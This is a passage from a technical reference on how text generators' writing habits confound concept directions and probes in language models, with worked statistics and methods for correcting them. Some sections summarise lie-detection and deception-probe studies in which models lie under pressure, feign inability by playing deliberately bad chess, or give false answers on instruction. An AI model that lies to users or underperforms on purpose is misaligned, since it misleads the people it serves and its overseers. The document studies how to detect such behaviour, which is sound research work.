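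If words alone separate the poles well, that is therefore a reason to inspect the words rather than discard the dataset. A researcher can list the words whose use differs most between the poles and ask whether each would still belong on the list if someone else had written the texts. "Resented" would for envy, but "startup" might not for ambition, since plenty of ambitious people have never founded one. In the stories about Petra, the bridge inspector, "haven't" would probably rank high because honest people often admit what they haven't checked. The word is related to honesty about limits but isn't part of it, which is why some of the setups put the negation in the overclaim.

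Words that naturally accompany a concept are difficult to check, because a direction might represent them instead of the concept. For example, a direction for envy might represent only resentful vocabulary. If the words and the concept always occur together in the original dataset, it can't show which one the direction represents. The researcher needs texts that contain one without the other, such as a story in which an envious character only compliments people. Similarly, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from the concept by varying the two independently.

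### Automated search for surface patterns

A researcher can only count the habits they have thought of, and a word counter can't express a pattern such as "has more than three list items". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model propose the patterns. They developed the method for text classifiers, not concept directions, but most of its steps carry over:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
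2. A model from another family, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary.
3. The researchers run the code on 5,000 examples and keep patterns that are significantly associated with a label. Each association must also hold in a separate part of the data, which guards against coincidences when there are hundreds of candidates.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen checks the label.
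5. The researchers compare the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. If removing the pattern makes the associated label less likely, the classifier was using it.

In a crowdsourced natural language inference dataset, 625 initial proposals led to ten final patterns. One was negation in the second sentence, which was associated with contradiction. Removing the negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 percentage points in BERT, an older language model trained on the task. Edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns and that RoBERTa, a related model, used six. A person who checked 100 edited texts from two tasks found that 94 kept the right label. A full run cost less than $10.

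The search also found patterns that single-word statistics missed. In a dataset of toxic comments, the ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults, while six of UNMASK's ten patterns involved mentions of religious, racial or other groups. A classifier that treats such mentions as toxic would flag harmless comments about those groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested film reviews, where words like "terrible" were strongly associated with negative labels. Removing them changed BERT's predictions by only 0.67 points on average in one dataset and 0.26 in another, so none of the 13 patterns they tested counted as exploited. They consider this the right outcome, because such words are part of what the task measures. But each edit had to keep the review negative, so other evidence of a negative opinion remained. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular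 words, but it may still have depended on negative vocabulary in general.

A test can also fail because it has too little data. The one pattern that neither model appeared to use had the strongest association with its label, with an odds ratio of about ten. Removing it changed the predictions by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed patterns did, but the test had only 27 edited examples.

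For a concept direction, a researcher can run the first three steps on the generated texts alone. For the edits, the subject model reads both versions of each text, and the researcher compares their scores along the direction. If removing a closing moral from honest stories lowers their honesty score, even though the characters are just as honest, the direction probably reflects closing morals as well as honesty. An edit can also change other things, so it helps to make control edits of similar size that leave the moral in place.

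The method's main limitation is that every pattern has to be written as code. Code can count exclamation marks, but it can't reliably detect that liars always get caught or that generous characters are always poor. For these patterns, a researcher could have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each text without seeing its label, and compare the answers between poles. This is less dependable than code. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B whether simple patterns were present, its answers matched the code's 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% for patterns that combined conditions or involved negation. Questions about plot have no exact answer to compare with, so a person should check a sample of the model's answers from each pole.

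## Comparing directions from different generators

Reading and counting can only find habits that someone thinks to look for. A researcher can also have a second generator write texts to the same prompt, compute the direction again and compare the two directions. This generator swap keeps the subject model, the layer and the definition of the concept the same. If both sets of texts are large, any difference between the directions comes from differences in what the generators wrote, including those no one has noticed.

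### Similar scores from different directions

Scherbakov and colleagues made this comparison for all their 1,036 concept pairs. They computed one vector from Qwen's stories and one from DeepSeek's, and used each to classify the other generator's stories. They also left out one language or genre at a time, computed a vector from the remaining stories, and compared it with a vector from the omitted ones. The ranges below cover three subject models.

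| Left out | Median AUROC on the stories left out | Median cosine with a vector from those stories |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two generators | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The choice of generator hardly affects AUROC. In a control with 375 stories per pole for each vector, a generator's own vector and the other generator's vector differed in AUROC by a median of at most 0.002 on the same stories. The two generators' directions still differ by far more than sampling noise can explain.

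Both results can hold because AUROC barely responds to the angle between two directions when the poles are far apart. Suppose a vector from generator A, scaled to length 1, scores generator B's stories. The gap between the poles' average scores equals the length of B's own vector times the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.87 therefore makes the gap 13% smaller than it would be with B's vector. If the scores on each pole follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ along both directions, then:

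AUROC = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 4.4 standard deviations. Shrinking the gap by 13%, to 3.8, lowers the AUROC only to 0.996. Even a cosine of 0.5 would still give an AUROC of 0.94.

The difference between the two vectors matters more for steering, because the researcher adds the whole vector. At a cosine of 0.87, the part of A's vector perpendicular to B's is √(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49 times as long as the whole vector. Steering with A's vector therefore also moves the activations, by about half the vector's length, in a direction that B's stories give no evidence for.

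The table overstates the difference between changing the generator and changing the genre. It compares a vector from one genre with an average over nine others, in which the peculiarities of each genre partly cancel, but compares a vector from one generator with only one other. If each genre adds its own part to the vector, and these parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other, a cosine of 0.92 with the average of nine implies a cosine of about 0.86 between two single genres. Correcting for the smaller number of stories in one genre raises this to about 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.92–0.93 for two single languages. Changing the generator therefore changes the direction about as much as moving from diaries to news reports, and more than moving from Spanish to German.

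### What a cosine of 0.87 implies

To see how far each vector might be from what the two have in common, we can write them as:

v_A = s + a

v_B = s + b

Here s is the shared part, and a and b are the parts specific to each generator. If all three are perpendicular and a and b are equally long, then:

cos(v_A, v_B) = |s|² / (|s|² + |a|²) = 0.87

cos(v_A, s) = |s| / √(|s|² + |a|²) = √0.87 ≈ 0.93

Each vector is therefore closer to the shared part than to the other vector, and the part specific to each generator is about 39% as long as the shared part.

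Without the assumption of equal lengths, the two vectors' cosines with s still multiply to 0.87, but one could be 0.99 and the other 0.88. Comparing only two generators can't determine which vector is closer to s. The specific parts, a and b, might also not be perpendicular. If one generator puts more lighthouses in the lonely stories and the other puts more in the joyful ones, a and b point in partly opposite directions, which further lowers the cosine between the two vectors.

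More importantly, the shared part, s, isn't necessarily the concept. In the earlier worked example, a habit with a 30-point gap between the poles turned the direction from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6). If both generators had that same gap, s would be (1, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the concept. Each generator's vector would then have a cosine of 0.93 × 0.86 ≈ 0.80 with the concept, compared with 0.93 without the shared habit. In both cases, the two vectors would have a cosine of 0.87 with each other, and the swap would give the same result.

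The two generators probably share habits. Proebsting and Poliak found that a classifier trained on one model's giveaways worked well on other models' text, and the generators here also received the same definitions and two worked examples. A cosine of 0.87 is therefore an optimistic estimate of how close the vectors are to the concept. But some of what is specific to each generator's vector may be legitimate. One generator may write about calm as composure and the other as relaxation, in which case swapping generators has revealed an ambiguity in the definition that the researcher can settle.

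### Two subject models and two sets of stories

The cosine between two directions measures how much they differ, but not which one is better. Judging that takes a standard that neither generator produced, such as human ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues had ratings of valence and arousal for their emotion words. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer between these ratings and the main axes of the emotion vectors, for every combination of subject model and stories.

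| Subject model | Stories written by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Either set of stories is good enough to find valence, so the weakness of Apertus's stories is specific to arousal. A researcher who used only Apertus's stories might have concluded that small models don't organise emotions by arousal.

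As with arousal, the valence results show no advantage for a model's own writing, since Gemma's stories raise the correlation by 0.04 in both subject models.

These figures are approximate because each is the best of at least 31 layers, and choosing the best layer favours lucky results. The valence difference shrinks when the layer is fixed in advance. At layer 23 of Apertus, the correlations are 0.72 and 0.75, and at layer 13 of Gemma they are 0.79 and 0.80.

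Hollowell found an arousal correlation of 0.67 with Claude's stories and treats it as a third value that may depend on the stories. But the subject model and the number of stories also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator. Hollowell has not yet tried a second generator and considers the outcome open, partly because Maheswaran and Desarkar found that emotion vectors from different datasets were interchangeable with little loss in performance. That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the others, because vectors can be interchangeable for classification and still point in noticeably different directions.

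### Pools of many generators

With more than two generators, a researcher can compare one generator with a pool, or leave one out of the pool. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) studied how deep in a model a concept becomes easiest to separate. Claude wrote the main dataset, which had 250 pairs of texts for each of seven concepts. Because the results might reflect Claude's own definitions, Henry repeated the analysis on four subject models with about 1,400 pairs from 14 generators in six model families. The concept categories stayed in broadly the same order, but the depth at which a single concept was easiest to separate moved by a median of about 9.4% of the model's depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model. Part of the shift could come from the larger number of pairs.

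Researchers often compute a concept's direction at the layer where its poles separate best. If that layer differs between two generators' texts, a researcher could mistake the effect of changing layers for an effect of the texts. When Henry found two separate peaks for one concept in the same model, the directions at those peaks had average cosines of only 0.12–0.41. It's safer to use the same layer for both generators.

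The pool also contained a fault that more generators couldn't fix. The pairs for moral valence were supposed to contrast texts with and without a moral charge, but many contrasted good with bad, so the negative texts expressed the concept too. In one study, 31 human raters checked ten pairs for this concept and found none clean. A probe separates such pairs perfectly and finds a stable direction, but that direction represents moral polarity rather than the presence of a moral charge. When the fault is in how the researcher sets up the contrast, every generator reproduces it, so it ends up in the part their directions share.

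Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, left out one generator at a time. Their probe reads a subject model's activations while that model reads an answer written by another model, and predicts whether the answer includes claims that its source documents don't support. The dataset has human labels and answers from six generators, including GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They ran three versions of the test on four subject models:

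1. They removed one generator's answers from the training data and kept the amount of data the same. Average AUROC changed by +0.002 to +0.004, so the probe did no worse on a generator it hadn't seen. For single generators, the change ranged from −0.012 to +0.027.
2. All six generators had answered the same prompts, so the test prompts were still in the training data with other generators' answers. After the researchers removed these prompts as well, the average change was −0.003.
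3. Leaving out a generator while keeping the dataset the same size also changes how much data comes from the others. When the researchers measured this effect separately and subtracted it, the remaining change was +0.001.

Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that removing a generator from the training data lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. This is reassuring for detection but less so for the direction itself, because by the formula above, a drop from 0.86 to 0.84 would fit a cosine of about 0.92. The setting is also easier than most in this reference. Five generators always remained in the training data, which dilutes the habits of each. The models also made unsupported claims while trying to answer questions, whereas a generator asked for a hallucination may write a stereotyped one. All six generators date from 2023, so the test doesn't cover recent ones.

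The effect of the generator may also depend on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four generators write conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. The concept and the test set accounted for 42–45% of the variation in this number, while the generator, the subject model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. Within instruction following, however, the generator mattered about as much as the test set.

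The choice of situations in the texts made a larger difference. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of generated conversation and tested them on the other kinds in the same dataset. The typical AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations but only 0.80 for instruction following. A probe trained to detect unjustified refusals, for example, may miss a reply that contradicts its source. For a concept like this, using a second generator can't make up for missing situations. If the two generators write about different situations, swapping them will mix the effect of the situations with the effect of how each generator writes.

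### When the subject model writes its own texts

Researchers call text on-policy when the subject model wrote it in the setting they want to study, and off-policy when it came from elsewhere. Persona vectors are computed from on-policy answers. The emotion stories are only loosely on-policy, because Claude wrote them as a storyteller but the researchers mostly wanted to study it as an assistant.

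The main advantage of self-written text is that it reflects what the subject model associates with the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors were generally most active in the parts of its stories where a character expressed an emotion or a reader could infer one. This is evidence against a confound spread evenly through a story, such as its general style, but it can't rule out one that appears in the same sentences as the emotion, such as the bounced rent check in a story about desperation.

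On-policy text also suits monitoring a model's own answers, but it makes models harder to compare, because the text changes along with the model being studied. Hollowell avoided this by keeping Claude as the generator when studying Gemma.

Another, subtler risk is that some models process their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested for this using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its next-token prediction over many options and low when it concentrates on a few. They measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed answers that it and four other chat models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. The same was true of each of the other four models, so Llama's answers weren't simply easier to predict. The effect was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and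 grew with model size. The base version of Llama, which hadn't been trained as an assistant, did not show it.

The difference also appears in the activations. G. and Lindsey took conversations between a user and an assistant and replaced the assistant's turns with text from a small Qwen model. They kept the format the same and processed both versions with the same model. The activation patterns that track entropy and surprise (how low a probability that model had assigned to the latest token) were nearly perpendicular for the original and replacement turns.

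This effect, like a generator's other habits, largely cancels out if the subject model wrote both poles under similar conditions, but not if it wrote only one.

Persona vectors may have a milder version of the problem even though the subject model writes every answer. G. and Lindsey also had Llama write and read text under eight personas, and its entropy was lowest when it did both as its default assistant. A kind answer is probably closer to that default than a cruel one, so a direction for cruelty may include a general departure from the model's usual persona. A researcher can check for this by computing the subject model's average surprisal on each pole's texts. If the poles differ a lot, it's worth recomputing the direction from another generator's texts, which are off-policy on both poles.

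The results of van der Ben and colleagues don't rule out this risk, because their models were small and self-recognition is weak in small models. The results do show that a model's own stories aren't always the best for studying it, since Apertus's stories gave the weaker arousal axis in Apertus itself.

On-policy text is also not enough to make a detector general. Earlier lie detectors often failed on new kinds of lies, and researchers suspected that one cause was training on off-policy lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by collecting about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. In the basic procedure, they asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter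 of them.

Gemma 3 models trained to say whether a transcript of their own contained a lie reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, up from 0.60. On other kinds they reached only about 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't help. Training on one form of feigned inability transferred to another, deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't transfer to roleplay. The models seem to have learned the surface form of each setting.

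Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole models and didn't compute concept directions, so probes might behave differently. They also didn't train matched detectors on off-policy lies alone, so we can't tell from their results whether on-policy data helped somewhat. According to Checkervarty's summary, a study of probes by Kirch and colleagues found that how researchers generate the data matters most for behaviours defined by the intent of a response rather than its surface form. Deception is such a behaviour, so on-policy examples of it are worth having, as long as the researcher also tests on kinds of deception missing from the training data.

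### Running and reading a generator swap

A swap is most informative when the generator is the only thing that changes:

1. Choose generators from different model families, and give them the same definition, prompt and topics. For paired stories, decide whether they also get the same setups. Shared setups isolate differences in how the generators write, while separate setups also reveal differences in the situations they choose.
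2. Screen and relabel both sets in the same way, and use the same number of texts from each generator on each pole.
3. Compute every direction in the same subject model at the same layer, with the same method and format.
4. Split each generator's texts into two halves, keeping all the texts from one setup together. Compute a direction from each half.
5. Compare directions within each generator and between generators, then use each generator's direction to classify the other's texts.

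The comparison within each generator is needed because small datasets give low cosines even when the generators agree. If every direction comes from the same number of texts, dividing by the agreement within generators removes most of the effect of noise:

corrected cosine = cos(A, B) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the directions from the two halves of A's texts, and B₁ and B₂ are the directions from the two halves of B's. The researcher calculates cos(A, B) by averaging the cosines between A's halves and B's halves. Suppose the cosine between halves is 0.80 within each generator and averages 0.70 between generators. The corrected cosine is 0.70 / 0.80 ≈ 0.88, so noise accounts for more of the apparent disagreement than differences between the generators do.

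A third generator can show which direction is the outlier. If the specific parts are perpendicular, A's cosine with the shared part is:

cos(A, s) = √(cos(A, B) × cos(A, C) / cos(B, C))

For example, if the corrected cosines are 0.87 for A and B, 0.90 for A and C, and 0.80 for B and C, the estimated cosines with what all three have in common are 0.99 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.91 for C. A is then the most typical of the three, but not necessarily the most accurate, because all three may share a bias.

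To find out what the generators do differently, the researcher can scale both directions to length 1 and subtract one from the other. Most of the shared part cancels, and the remainder mainly represents differences between the generators' habits. The researcher can then read the stories that score highest and lowest along this difference, separately for each pole. They may find, for example, that one generator's liars confess while the other's get away with it, and can then count the confessions in both sets.

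The interpretation depends on both the cosine and the AUROC. If the corrected cosine is close to 1 and each direction classifies the other generator's texts well, there is no evidence of a problem from the swap, though the generators may still share habits. If the cosine is clearly lower but classification is still good, as Scherbakov and colleagues found, either direction is good enough to detect the concept in similar texts. Claims about exact angles need more care. For instance, the vector for earning trust versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with the general valence component, which is higher than the typical cosine between two generators' vectors for one concept. Before interpreting a small difference between two concepts, a researcher should check that it appears with each generator.

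If A's direction works poorly on B's texts, the next step is to test B's own direction on new texts from B. If it also works poorly, B's texts may express the concept weakly or have wrong labels. If it works well, then probably either the two generators wrote about different versions of the concept, or at least one direction relies on a cue that the other generator doesn't use. Averaging the two directions would hide this difference, so the researcher should first recheck the concept's definition and the texts.

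## Reducing the generator's share of the direction

A researcher who knows or suspects that one of the generator's habits is part of the direction can correct the finished direction or change the texts and compute it again. Correcting the direction takes less work because neither pole needs new stories. But a researcher can't tell from the poles alone which part of their difference comes from the concept and which from a habit, so every correction relies on an assumption about how to separate the two.

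### Projecting out neutral components

One common correction removes whatever varies most in texts without the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues applied it to their emotion vectors. It has three steps:

1. Run the subject model on a neutral set and record its activations at the layer of the direction.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these activations, and keep the smallest number of components that together explain at least 50% of the variance.
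3. Subtract the direction's projection onto each of these components.

As a formula, with each component pₖ scaled to length 1:

v′ = v − Σ (v · pₖ) pₖ

The procedure assumes that the generator's habits are among the main things that vary in the neutral set, and that the concept is not. The direction from the earlier example, (1, 0.6), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the habit, illustrates what happens when this assumption holds and when it fails.

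| What varies most in the neutral set | Component removed | Direction afterwards | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Something unrelated, in a third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.86 |
| A mixture of the concept and the habit | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.35, −0.26) | 0.80 |
| The concept | (1, 0) | (0, 0.6) | 0 |

The correction works perfectly in the first case and does nothing in the second. In the third, it makes the direction worse, and steering with the corrected direction would also push the model away from the habit. In the fourth, it leaves only the habit in the direction.

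A habit can be removed only if it appears in some neutral texts and not in others. If every neutral text ended with a moral, principal component analysis would subtract the morals as part of the average, and no component would represent them.

A set of texts can also be neutral for one concept but not for another. Factual questions and answers contain little emotion, but some answers are more certain than others, so the set's main components could overlap with a direction for intellectual honesty. Before removing a component, a researcher can check for this overlap by reading the neutral texts that score highest and lowest on it.

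### Neutral dialogues and neutral stories

Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors from stories, but their neutral texts were dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. They prompted a model for a mix of programming tasks, factual questions, office work and practical advice, with system instructions at the start of some dialogues. They banned any expression of feelings, including pleasantries such as "Great question!".

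The main components of such a set probably separate code from prose, or long answers from short ones. Typical story features, such as a slack jaw or a closing moral, rarely occur in these dialogues, so this projection is unlikely to remove them. It is better suited to reducing irrelevant variation when the vectors are used on conversations, as they were in much of the project. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuations and that their qualitative findings also hold without it. They expect some confounds to remain even with the projection.

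However, the projection changes the vectors appreciably. Hollowell generated 500 dialogues with the same prompt, five for each of the 100 story topics, and found that the projection removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance in Gemma 2 27B. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length has a cosine of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with its original. That is nearly as large a change as Scherbakov and colleagues found when they swapped generators, though they studied other models. Hollowell gives only one result both with and without the projection, and it changed little. The correlation between a vector's length and its emotion's position on the valence axis was 0.41 with the projection and 0.37 without it.

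Neutral stories on the same topics would match the emotional stories more closely. They would also vary in setting, point of view and type of ending, so the projection could remove more of the generator's habits in these. But it may be hard to get a generator to write a story about an eviction with no emotion in it. If some of the "neutral" stories are slightly sad, the projection could remove sadness too. Even perfectly neutral stories wouldn't contain habits that appear only with the concept, such as the bounced rent check in a story about desperation.

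After Van der Ben and colleagues applied the projection using 40 neutral stories, the arousal axis still depended heavily on which model had written the emotional stories. A larger set of neutral stories might have removed more of the generator's influence, since 40 texts can have at most 39 components.

Other projects have used different sets of text for the same step. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues, noting that the original study doesn't specify the size of its set. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulating legal proceedings, used 250 neutral stories. After the projection, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23 in new stories, compared with 12 by chance. This doesn't show that the projection helped, because the paper compares the result only with chance, not with the unprojected vectors.

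### How much the projection helps

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did compare the two versions. They computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models, using online comments that people had labelled. Their neutral set was 12,810 comments from the same source, so it matched the emotional texts closely.

| Measure | Model size (parameters) | Without projection | With projection |
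|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC for detecting emotions | 0.5 billion | 0.616 | 0.883 |
| | 3 billion | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine between the emotion-based valence direction and a sentiment direction from tweets | 0.5 billion | 0.076 | 0.717 |
| | 3 billion | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the eight emotion scores, on tweets | 0.5 billion | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| | 3 billion | 90.7% | 90.1% |

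The first two measures improved greatly, but probably for a reason that has little to do with writing habits. At the selected layers, a single component explained more than 99% of the variance in the neutral comments. When activations vary that much along one axis, a direction that lies even slightly along it can produce scores dominated by that variation. For instance, if the standard deviation along the axis is 100, a direction with a component of only 0.1 along it adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every score. Removing the axis removes this noise. The choice of a 50% threshold hardly mattered here, because any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed the same component.

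The sentiment classifier didn't improve, probably because it combined all eight scores and could learn to cancel the shared noise by itself. Khan and colleagues caution that the projection may also discard relevant information, and they report results for both versions throughout.

People wrote these comments, so the experiment can't show whether the projection removes a generator's habits. It is still good evidence that the projection can make a direction much more usable in a model with one dominant axis of variation.

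Removing a component can also remove too much. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied four emotion directions in a speech model and removed the main component they shared. The cosine between angry and happy fell from 0.69 to −0.56, which means they then pointed in largely opposite directions, though both emotions are high in energy. Three of the four directions had cosines of 0.89–0.94 with the shared component, so removing it took away 79–88% of their squared length. The component almost certainly overlapped with the concepts because it came from the emotion directions themselves and not from neutral text. The paper also tested keeping a fraction of the component, which is sensible when a component seems to contain both the concept and something else.

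A researcher should therefore report how much of the direction's squared length the projection removed and keep the original direction for comparison. A large loss could mean that the direction was mostly noise or that the projection removed the concept.

### Removing one suspected habit

A researcher who suspects a particular habit can find a direction for it even if it doesn't vary in a general neutral set. They can take texts without the concept, have a language model write one version of each with the habit and one without it, and compute the difference in means. They can then project the resulting direction out of the concept direction.

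The pairs won't be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the scores of several judges, similarly uses rewritten texts to find out how judges respond to an irrelevant attribute. Its analysis separates the intended change from three kinds of error: accidental changes to what the judges are supposed to assess, other unintended changes, and noise. It concludes that the errors don't have to be zero but should be small compared with the intended change.

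In the worked example, suppose that adding a closing moral also makes the characters seem slightly more honest, so the estimated direction for the habit is (0.3, 2) instead of (0, 2). Projecting this imperfect estimate out of (1, 0.6) still raises the cosine with the concept from 0.86 to 0.99, giving about (0.89, −0.13).

This correction is riskier when the generator's habit overlaps with the concept, as large numbers overlapped with risk in the card game that Kocielnik and colleagues used.

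### Filtering through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Only a few latents are active for any text. Ideally, each one represents a single recognisable feature, such as talk of the sea, whereas an ordinary activation mixes many features.

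Zhao and colleagues used this tool to reduce noise in concept directions:

1. Convert the activations for every text on both poles into latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, there were 131,072 latents per text.
2. Score each latent by the difference between its averages on the two poles, divided by the sum of its variances on them.
3. Multiply the k latents with the highest scores by a factor between 10 and 100, and leave the others unchanged.
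4. Reconstruct the activations, add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and compute the direction as usual.

They steered the model on six concepts, with 50 prompts each, and measured how much steering increased the share of answers with the intended behaviour. For difference-in-means directions, the filter raised this figure by 6.7 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for political speech, from 20% to 36%, and the smallest was for corrigibility, from 28% to 30%. For directions from a trained classifier, the average gain was 9 points.

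The filter helped on all six concepts, but with 50 prompts, a difference of 2 percentage points is only one answer. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five multiplication factors, so part of the gain may come from choosing a favourable combination. When they amplified latents outside the top k instead, steering generally got worse, which supports the idea that those latents are mostly noise. In some cases, however, it worked about as well.

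The method can't reliably separate the concept from a generator's habits, because it selects latents that differ between the poles, and a habit that has entered the direction also differs between them. Suppose that the concept and the habit in the worked example each had their own latent. The habit's score would be 0.6 / 1.8 ≈ 0.33. If the concept's strength has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each pole, its score is 2, and amplifying the top latent tenfold gives (10, 0.6), which is almost exactly the concept. If the standard deviation is 2, the concept's score is only 0.125, so the method amplifies the habit instead and gives (1, 6), which has a cosine of 0.16 with the concept. A habit that appeared in every positive text and no negative one would have no variance within either pole, so it would always rank first.

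The filter is therefore useful against features that vary randomly within the poles, but it can strengthen a consistent bias. A researcher can read the texts that most strongly activate each of the top latents and leave out any latent that represents one of the generator's habits. This only works for models that already have a sparse autoencoder, and it may miss habits spread over many latents. Zhao and colleagues' datasets contained multiple-choice questions, reviews, political speech and tweets, not generated stories, so their results don't show how often a generator's habits would be among the top k latents.

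### Balancing the poles and mixing generators

Making a habit equally frequent on both poles removes it from the difference in means, whatever its effect on the activations. In the worked example, the habit appears in 700 of 1,000 positive texts and 400 of 1,000 negative ones. A researcher can give each positive text with the habit a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and each one without it a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. The weighted frequency is then 40% on both poles, and the direction becomes (1, 0).

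Weighting makes the average noisier, because 300 of the 1,000 positive texts now provide 60% of the weight. The average is about as noisy as one taken over 700 unweighted texts. Weighting also works for only a few habits at a time, because ten yes-or-no habits have 1,024 possible combinations, many of which wouldn't occur in the dataset. If every positive text contains the habit, there are no texts without it to weight more heavily, so the researcher has to generate some.

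Differences that belong to the concept, such as the word "resented" in stories about envy, should stay unbalanced.

Mixing generators can also reduce the effect of habits that nobody has identified. In the earlier estimate from Scherbakov and colleagues' results, one generator's direction had a cosine of 0.93 with the shared part. Under the same assumptions, averaging the directions from two generators raises the cosine to 0.96, and averaging four raises it to 0.98, so most of the benefit comes from the first few generators.

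Adding more generators does not remove the habits that all of them share. Each generator should also write the same share of the text for one pole as for the other, because otherwise differences between generators become confounds.

### Adding styles

A researcher can also ask the generator for the same content in several styles. If the habit with the 30-point gap occurs only in the generator's plain style, adding an equal number of texts in each of four other styles reduces the gap to 6 points. The direction becomes (1, 0.12), with a cosine of 0.99. If the habit has the same gap in every style, adding styles changes neither the gap nor the direction.

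Kumar tested this approach on deception probes. Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Probes trained on these answers had an AUROC of almost 1 on other answers in the same plain style. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a poet. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the larger drop to the 27-billion-parameter model following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues that the probe relied on.

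Next, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. This produced the high scores on unseen styles mentioned earlier. But in the largest model, the new probe also used a different layer, and most of the apparent recovery came with that change.

| Training data for the 27-billion-parameter model | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
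|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, adding styles raised the AUROC by 0.062. Nearly all of the gain came from sarcastic answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932, and Shakespearean ones, where it rose from 0.902 to 0.999. Adding styles helped, but Kumar's conclusion that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data is too strong. Layer 27 had looked slightly better than the others on plain answers, so researchers should compare layers on varied texts before choosing one.

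The varied training data also left a more basic confound in place. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, depending on the model, the answer was correct despite the instruction to lie. The original probe for the largest model separated these examples from honest answers almost as well as it separated false answers from honest ones (AUROC 0.998 versus 1.000). It therefore seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or some effect of it, rather than whether the answer is false. Every style used the same pair of instructions, so adding styles couldn't separate the effect of the instruction from the falsity of the answer. Kumar acknowledges this and suggests that a decisive test would need cases where the model deceives without a system prompt telling it to.

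### Rewriting twice

A researcher can start with existing texts and ask a language model to change only the concept, instead of generating both poles from scratch. The model will probably make other changes too, such as correcting typos or tidying the format. If the researcher compares the originals with the rewrites, these changes enter the direction because they appear only in the rewrites.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a simple way to cancel them. They were studying reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training, and wanted to measure how much a single attribute of a response affects its score. Their method has three steps:

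1. Have a language model rewrite each response so that the attribute switches to its opposite and nothing else changes.
2. Have it rewrite the result to switch the attribute back.
3. Compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original.

Both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so its usual side effects appear in both.

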